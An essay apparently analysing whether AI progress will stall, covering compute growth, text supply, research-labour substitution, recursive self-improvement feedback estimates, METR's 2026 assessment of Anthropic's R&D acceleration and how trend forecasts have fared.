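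The result depends heavily on how fast capital and AI workers wear out. Google expects its servers to last about six years, so it has to replace roughly a sixth of them each year. If all capital and AI workers wore out at that rate, growth would fall from 30% to about 13%, and if each AI worker cost $150,000, the country couldn't replace what wore out. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that countries can invest more. Even if 30% of the stock wore out every year, investing 40% of GDP, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring growth back to 30%.

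The calculation also requires AI that can replace people in most jobs. In Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses a model in which the remaining human work is a bottleneck:

gain in productivity = 1 / (ρ + (1−ρ)/λ)

ρ is the share of tasks that AI can't do, and λ is how much more productive AI is than people at the rest. If ρ is 10%, productivity can rise at most tenfold, however fast and cheap AI becomes at the other 90%. This is a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5, close to the 0.4 that Weitzman estimated for Soviet industry. People would then hold back output as scarce workers did in Soviet factories, unless AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

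AI companies can buy more chips without transforming the whole economy, though. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. If AI spending grew 40% a year, in line with that revenue, and compute per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, compute would roughly double every year. That is half the old growth rate on a log scale, but far above the 1.4-fold a year in Nesov's slowdown. Some AI products still lose money. Meta says its AI agent, Muse, uses a great deal of compute, and the company is relying on cost efficiency improving more than tenfold within a year to help make Muse profitable.

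Revenue might even grow faster than compute. Epoch AI starts from the fact that a company can train a model once and then run many copies of it. With twice as many chips, the company can run twice as many copies. It can also spend twice as much compute on training, which makes each copy more productive. In symbols,

output = constant × I·T^c

where I is the compute used to run the model, T is the compute used to train it, and c measures how well training compute can replace running compute. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute would then quadruple output, even though the extra training reduces the loss by only a few percent. But the trade-off works only over a few orders of magnitude, and extra output lowers prices, so revenue would grow by less than output.

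### How much a compute slowdown would slow progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Each 1% more effective compute raises it by γ%, which they estimate at about 0.45%.
2. Better methods come from experiments, and compute is the only input to those experiments. Ideas get harder to find, as in Erdil's model, so in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
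3. Companies split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so both grow at the same rate g.

Combining them gives

growth of the time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

Everything on the right-hand side except g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, the ratio of those rates is enough for a forecast, without separate estimates of γ, λ and β.

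The researchers then used OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, which implies that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In that case, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, rather than by 2029 under the old trend. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

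To check the first assumption, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose in a nearly straight line with compute on a log scale, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When they allowed for this levelling off, the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. Counting human researchers as a second input to progress makes less difference, because halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

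Compute and time horizons rose together for years, but that alone can't show that compute made time horizons longer. That conclusion comes from the model's assumption that AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of compute. Time horizons have grown faster since the paper appeared, so its dates are probably too late even if the proportional rule is right.

The rule can still translate slower compute growth into slower progress. The table assumes that compute had been growing fourfold a year:

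| New growth of compute | If horizons had doubled every 7 months | If they had doubled every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2× a year | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1.4× a year | 29 months | 16 months |

Even in the bottom row, the time horizon keeps growing exponentially, by at least a third a year. This is far slower than in the past, but much faster than anything in the history of economic growth.

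A slowdown in compute growth might take years to show up in AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that efficiency growth adjusts to compute growth within months. But a commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If the commenter is right, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032.

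### The supply of text

Companies can order more chips, but people write new text at a much slower pace. A common approximation for the compute in a training run is C = 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens of text. If a developer uses r tokens for each parameter, then

D = √(r·C/6)

Four times as much compute therefore needs only twice as much text. But r depends on the model's design. Nesov cites about 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3's largest model, and estimates about 240 tokens per parameter in use for a mixture-of-experts model that uses one thirty-second of its network at a time. Such models need less compute to reach a given quality but more text to make the best use of that compute.

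| Operations in the training run | Text needed at r = 40 | Text needed at r = 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 26 trillion tokens | 63 trillion tokens |
| 4 × 10^27 | 160 trillion tokens | 400 trillion tokens |
| 5 × 10^28 | 580 trillion tokens | 1,400 trillion tokens |

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering, according to an estimate that covers the years before 2023. Two models released in 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Developers can also reuse text. In a 2023 experiment, training on the same text five times worked nearly as well as training on five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat.

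At 10^26 operations, then, text is not scarce, since 13 trillion good tokens used five times would be enough. Nesov's 2028 run would have to use 100 trillion tokens 14 times, and he doubts that this would work well. Anthropic's smaller training runs have postponed the shortage as well as saving money. (The repetition experiment used fewer than a trillion tokens. One commenter suspected that larger collections already contain the same ideas many times over, so repeating them would help less.)

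Barak doesn't believe in a "data wall". He agrees that more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns, but thinks recent progress mostly did not come from collecting more text from the internet. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves while acting in simulations and the real world.

Reinforcement learning produces data of this kind, because the model learns from its own attempts. The developer needs problems with checkable answers but doesn't need human-written solutions.

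In 2025 it was unclear whether reinforcement learning taught models anything new. Nesov cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts and then did better. Training had apparently made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, without enabling them to solve new ones. If this were always true, the original model would limit how far reinforcement learning could go, and that model would still depend on human text.

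Nesov noted that more training might change the result, as it had for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go far better than people by playing against itself.

### Copying human knowledge and adding to it

Training a language model on human text resembles catch-up growth, because the model learns from what people have already worked out, much as Japan learned from American factories. If human knowledge is the limit, AI progress should slow as models approach the level of the best experts.

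The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 are strong evidence against such a limit. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Computers have checked both proofs. Experts had tried to settle these questions for years, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training text.

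They did build on human mathematics, as any mathematician does. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI adopted the method for the Navier–Stokes proof after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, that proof is weaker evidence that AI can find new approaches, although the system still had to complete an argument that no one had published. The dispute doesn't affect the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

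The results don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. A model that only occasionally has the right idea could still prove a new theorem if many copies try different approaches and a proof checker picks out the rare success. Better pretraining seems to have helped too. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, compared with GPT-4's loss of 0.91. Whichever kind of training is responsible, models that learned largely from human text have gone beyond what people had written.

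Mathematics suits this unusually well because a computer can check a proof quickly. A new drug has to go through trials, and a new business plan may take years to succeed or fail. Barak expects progress would slow if models had to run scientific experiments or act in the world to improve further, though he had seen no sign of this when he wrote. AI could therefore still reach the limit that Japan reached in some fields. Once it had learned what people already know, it would have to wait for the results of experiments, as human researchers do.

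## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

If compute grows more slowly, AI companies could still maintain the pace of progress by improving their methods faster. They can add research labour by running more of their own models, but testing the models' ideas still takes compute. The fourth premise of the stall argument, that efficiency gains won't make up for slower growth in compute, therefore depends on how much the added labour can achieve when compute for experiments is scarce.

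### When research speeds itself up

Economists often describe innovation with a law of motion from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A gives the growth rate in the same form as Erdil's model, where a higher β makes improvements get harder to find more quickly:

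g_A = θ·R^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 1, doubling efficiency halves its growth rate unless research effort doubles too. Economists call λ/β the return to research. In the long run, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep productivity growing steadily.

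AI could change this because better algorithms would also let a company run more AI researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) imagine an AI that can fully replace a human researcher and needs c units of compute to run. A company with K units for running it can run A·K/c copies, so doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles the number of researchers without new chips. If these copies do nearly all the research, the growth rate of A, g_A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up by itself when λ is greater than β.

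For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research but makes improvements only 1.4 times as hard to find, so the next doubling takes 29% less time. If β is 1.5 instead, improvements become 2.8 times as hard to find and the next doubling takes 41% longer.

### Researchers without enough experiments

So far, research effort has consisted only of labour. Adding compute for experiments, E, to the CES function gives

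R = [0.55·L^(−p) + 0.45·E^(−p)]^(−1/p)

where L is labour and the elasticity of substitution σ is again 1/(1+p). When σ is 1, the function becomes L^0.55·E^0.45. The weights are Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate, as Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports. Labour here means how fast the researchers work. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain is worth as much to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

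With E fixed at 1 and λ equal to 1, more labour speeds up the discovery of better methods by these factors:

| Labour | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 1.7× | 2.7× | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| 100× | 1.7× | 4.5× | 12.6× | 41× |
| Unlimited | 1.7× | 6.4× | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.4, which is also what Weitzman estimated for capital and labour in Soviet industry, p is 1.5. Ten times the labour shrinks the first term in the bracket from 0.55 to 0.017. The bracket is then 0.467, so the speed-up is 1.66. Unlimited labour removes the first term, but the speed-up is only 0.45^(−2/3), or 1.70. If the company had ten times as much labour and ten times as much compute for experiments, research would go ten times as fast at any elasticity.

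These limits matter for the fourth premise. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, and then compute stops growing. To keep up the old pace, efficiency would have to grow 24-fold a year, which is 1.8 times as fast on a log scale. At an elasticity of 1, researchers could at first achieve this by working 2.8 times as fast, but at 0.4 no increase in their speed would be enough.

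The elasticity also determines whether research can keep speeding itself up on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, this happens when the return to research is greater than 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, labour counts for only 55% of research, so the return has to be greater than 1.8. If the elasticity is below 1, compute eventually holds research back however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if improvements got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

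### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, bought between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs uses more of whatever gets cheaper. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, it should increase research compute per employee by σ%:

ln(compute per employee) = σ·ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

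Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the developers raised compute per employee by an even larger proportion. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was 2.58, so labour should be a good substitute for compute.

But an experiment on a 2024 model takes far more compute than one on a 2016 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. By this measure, experiments got more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

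Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that stay small while the best models grow. If the most valuable methods work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the second version is closer to the truth. Better research could also help companies predict large-scale results from small runs, but the estimates don't account for this.

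The data are too weak to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they were trying to measure.

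The assumed share of compute for experiments may also be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. That would make compute for experiments nine times as large as that for final runs, instead of a third as large, though the two sources may define experiments differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

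### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

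Kwa calculated what eight times as much code could mean for research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives √8, or 2.8 times as much research per person. The result barely depends on how easily coding can replace other work. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, researchers move most of their coding time to other work, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce that much code. The extra time for other work keeps the overall gain at 2.75 times. If the elasticity is 3, AI has made coding only 4.2 times as fast, but researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and the gain is 3.07 times.

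Eight times as much code may be less than eight times as useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of the gain falls to around 2. Because writing code has become so easy, researchers may also write code they hardly need. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which by Greenblatt's weights speeds up research and development 1.7-fold if compute doesn't change. Doubling the speed of research and development would take a gain of about 3.5.

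### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to get the strength of the feedback from better AI to better research and back:

1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year.
2. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9% since companies introduced coding agents.
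3. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, so a gain of one point takes about 15% more efficiency.

For the feedback to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. At 9%, the strength of the feedback is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another that is 0.6 times as large. The total is about two and a half times the original improvement, but growth still fades unless people or compute are added from outside.

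The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been growing. If efficiency grew sixfold a year while research inputs grew threefold, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, almost exactly the estimated gain. If efficiency grew tenfold, the threshold falls to 7% and the feedback is already strong enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimated gain of 9% is a rough calculation from reported gains in engineers' productivity, and that the true figure has recently been rising.

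Even a strong feedback loop can be temporary. Suppose a training run spends equal amounts of compute on two necessary steps, and AI researchers know how to improve only one of them. If they eliminate all the compute that step needs, overall efficiency at most doubles. Because AI probably helps most where it can check results easily, Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to make growth come in spurts.

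In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. More efficient models supply more labour, but people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, so unlimited AI labour raises research output about 6-fold if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

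For research to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, improvements in capability and in efficiency both need a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Research keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The share is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

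This 49% is probably too high for a company whose compute is fixed, because the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out compute for experiments. The model still shows that the rate of efficiency growth is the most useful thing to measure. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether research keeps accelerating, more than learning everything else in the model would.

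### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and did not test the unreleased models itself.

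Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers go faster. It withheld details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, the measurement most needed for Tadepalli's simulations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most here.

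Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

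That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

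METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

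Doubling the rate of overall progress takes a much larger gain in labour. Training compute supplies part of the progress, so if its growth hasn't changed, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes it grows two to three times as fast. With equal weights on labour and experiments, that takes a four- to ninefold gain in labour. She thinks the gain may have reached tenfold by October, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

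METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold speed-up, is also some evidence against a very low elasticity. If σ were 0.4 and compute for experiments had stayed on its old trend, AI labour could have made efficiency grow at most 1.7 times as fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency supplies 54% of progress, so overall progress would have sped up at most 1.4-fold. If the true speed-up was 1.9-fold, either the elasticity is higher or compute for experiments rose above its old trend. However, METR found a 1.4-fold speed-up when it included all developers, so a low elasticity remains possible.

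### The dispute over research compute

One objection to METR's 80% concerns extra compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can run many more experiments without speeding up the growth of its final training runs.

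The calculation uses Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI doubles research labour and the company responds by doubling compute for experiments, research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a log scale, labour supplies 55% of that gain and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% is still attributed to factors such as hiring.

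Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Research compute was already growing before AI helped much, so it can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up. It also makes sense for Anthropic to double compute along with labour only if the price of compute stays the same. If each doubling of research compute doubled the cost of adding more, Anthropic would do best to add only 28% more compute when labour doubles. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 62% and compute's 18%. METR's original figure becomes more accurate as compute gets scarcer.

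The two sides also answer different questions. In growth accounting, an economist credits capital with what it adds to output, whatever made people invest in it. If rising TFP sustained the 8% growth in Krugman's example, the economist would still credit capital with 3.2 points of it, although capital could not keep growing without the rise in TFP. Similarly, AI may have caused the whole 80% if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if the company could no longer add compute, because the company would lose the part that compute supplied. Tadepalli draws a similar conclusion for policy, favouring regulations that restrict research compute.

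### Why AI labour differs from Soviet labour

Soviet planners could not produce the labour they lacked, but an AI company can produce research labour by running more copies of a model. Its scarce input is compute for experiments. Chip factories can produce more compute, so the supply should keep growing, though more slowly.

AI labour still uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. If AI did all the research, the best split under Greenblatt's weights would be 55% of research compute for running AI researchers and 45% for experiments. Once a company with a fixed supply of chips reached that split, it could add labour only by becoming more efficient.

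That might or might not be enough to replace the growth of compute. Suppose that efficiency has been growing sixfold a year and research inputs threefold, and that compute for both training and research then stops growing:

1. The return to research is ln 6 / ln 3, or 1.63.
2. To replace the lost fourfold growth in training compute, efficiency has to grow 24-fold a year.
3. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so research effort has to grow 7-fold a year (ln 24 divided by 1.63 is 1.95, the logarithm of 7).
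4. Labour supplies 55% of research effort and compute for experiments is fixed, so labour has to grow 35-fold a year.
5. If AI does all the research, a 24-fold gain in efficiency gives the company 24 times as many AI researchers, which is too few.

The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of past efficiency growth:

| Past growth of efficiency | Growth needed after compute stops | Growth in labour needed | Growth in labour from better efficiency |
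|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 12× a year | 92× a year | 12× a year |
| 6× a year | 24× a year | 35× a year | 24× a year |
| 10× a year | 40× a year | 25× a year | 40× a year |

Progress slows in the top two rows, while in the bottom row AI researchers more than make up for the missing compute. The calculation assumes that AI can already do every research task and that methods that save compute in training save just as much when a model runs. It also counts only the number of AI researchers, not how good they are. If newer models are better researchers as well as needing less compute to run, progress could continue in the middle row too. All three rows use an elasticity of 1. At 0.4, progress would slow in every row, because even unlimited labour would make research only 1.7 times as fast.

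## How AI trend forecasts have fared

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that AI was reaching the limits of scaling. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His remark got a lot of attention because he had long been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall."

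Progress then sped up. In Epoch AI's figures, the best model without reasoning at the time was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 134 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, scores 138. The reasoning model o3 followed in April with 147, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year. Extending that pace from October 2024 gives 144 for June 2026, 18 points too low, so even a forecaster who had dismissed the reports and expected steady progress would have been too pessimistic.

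Sutskever's remark was only about pretraining, and OpenAI's data partly support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the opposite lesson from the same data, because GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026 did reach a lower loss. Scaling up pretraining therefore still worked when OpenAI did it, but most of its models in those years did not benefit from it.

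The people who predicted in 2024 that AI progress would stall had noticed a real slowdown in one source of progress. They wrongly assumed that no other source would replace it, even though OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the reports of a slowdown. A similar shift happened in Singapore, where better-educated workers took over as a source of growth when the investment share levelled off.

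### The trends since 2024

Three measures now show faster progress than before, though the pace did not change at the same time in all of them:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Start of the later pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the best models | 6 points a year (models without reasoning) | 14 points a year (reasoning models) | September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.5 months | 2024 |
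| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

The size of the ECI speed-up depends on how one divides the data. When Epoch AI split the record scores by date instead of by type of model, it found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. The same method shows growth in METR's time horizon speeding up by 40% in October 2024.

*METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, which makes horizons about ten times longer each year. Individual models fit this trend well. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from late November, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If horizons still doubled every seven months, Opus 4.5 would have reached only about 3 hours and 15 minutes. At the faster pace, the best models would have passed 16 hours in about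 May 2026. The trend held for about as long as anyone could check it, since METR was already warning by then that its tasks could not measure horizons that long.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would move a forecast date by only about four months, because it shifts the whole curve without changing its slope.

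An error that grows over time would matter more. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that most of METR's original tasks came from a collection in which about 34% of the tasks have public solutions. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions, their horizons are overestimated by more than those of older models, and the trend is too steep. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias, which would arise if METR hired more skilled people to do the harder tasks.

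Epoch AI has also tested which kinds of curve make good forecasts. It fitted eight kinds to the data up to a certain date, compared their predictions with the models that came later, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also did well on individual measures. Epoch AI mainly compared forecasts over six months, and a straight line and a gently steepening curve are hard to tell apart over that period, although their predictions would be very different over three years.

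The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for those conditions. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the measure could have missed a speed-up. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

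### The break in OpenAI's loss

The fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 is the most dramatic of these changes and the hardest to interpret. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since then as it did before. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Yet neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration.

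In December 2026, three METR researchers suggested a reason for the mismatch. A model's performance depends partly on how well it predicts each piece of text and partly on how well it uses a long chain of these pieces, as when it reasons before answering. Loss measures only the first ability, while the capability indexes reflect both. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in the second ability before 2026 and more in the first since then. If so, the sudden fall in loss would reflect a change in the source of progress, not necessarily faster progress overall. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and the researchers call it only a possible explanation.

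gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation of the break itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up with where it would have been anyway. On METR's fitted lines, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from early 2024 to November 2026. That is less than half the recent pace, though still more than twice the old one. Harrison's account of the Soviet 1950s is similar, since much of that growth was recovery from the war and forecasters who extended it were bound to be disappointed.

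Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that never paused would have less to catch up on. But catching up does not explain Anthropic's own speed-up, so it is probably not the only cause.

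The break could also be partly a measurement error. The researcher Toby Ord has pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did. This is less worrying because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the losses of 19 other models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, and found that the three sets of results agreed closely. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later break look sharper.

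These explanations lead to different forecasts. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI associates its first groundbreaking mathematics with a loss of 0.76. A fall from there to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent pace, 14 months at the average pace since early 2024, and more than three years at the old pace. Even a correct forecast of the loss would leave out what most people want to know, because Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be.

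### Output without natural units

Loss and capability scores can even disagree about which model is better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, whose losses are about the same although o3 scores some 20 points higher. Adding GPT-4.5 makes the disagreement plainer:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About the same as o3 | 129 |
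| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Lower than the other two | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About the same as GPT-4o | 147 |

Someone who followed only the loss would have called GPT-4.5 an important advance and o3 no advance. Techkoll reports Kaplan's general point that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but hardly changed the loss.

Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss leaves out. He fitted the ECI scores of the 19 downloadable models to their loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would not show up in the loss. The method resembles growth accounting, with lower loss in place of inputs and everything else in the residual. As in growth accounting, the two parts are hard to separate,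 because newer models tend to have both lower loss and better later training. The wide range of model sizes helps to separate them, but the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

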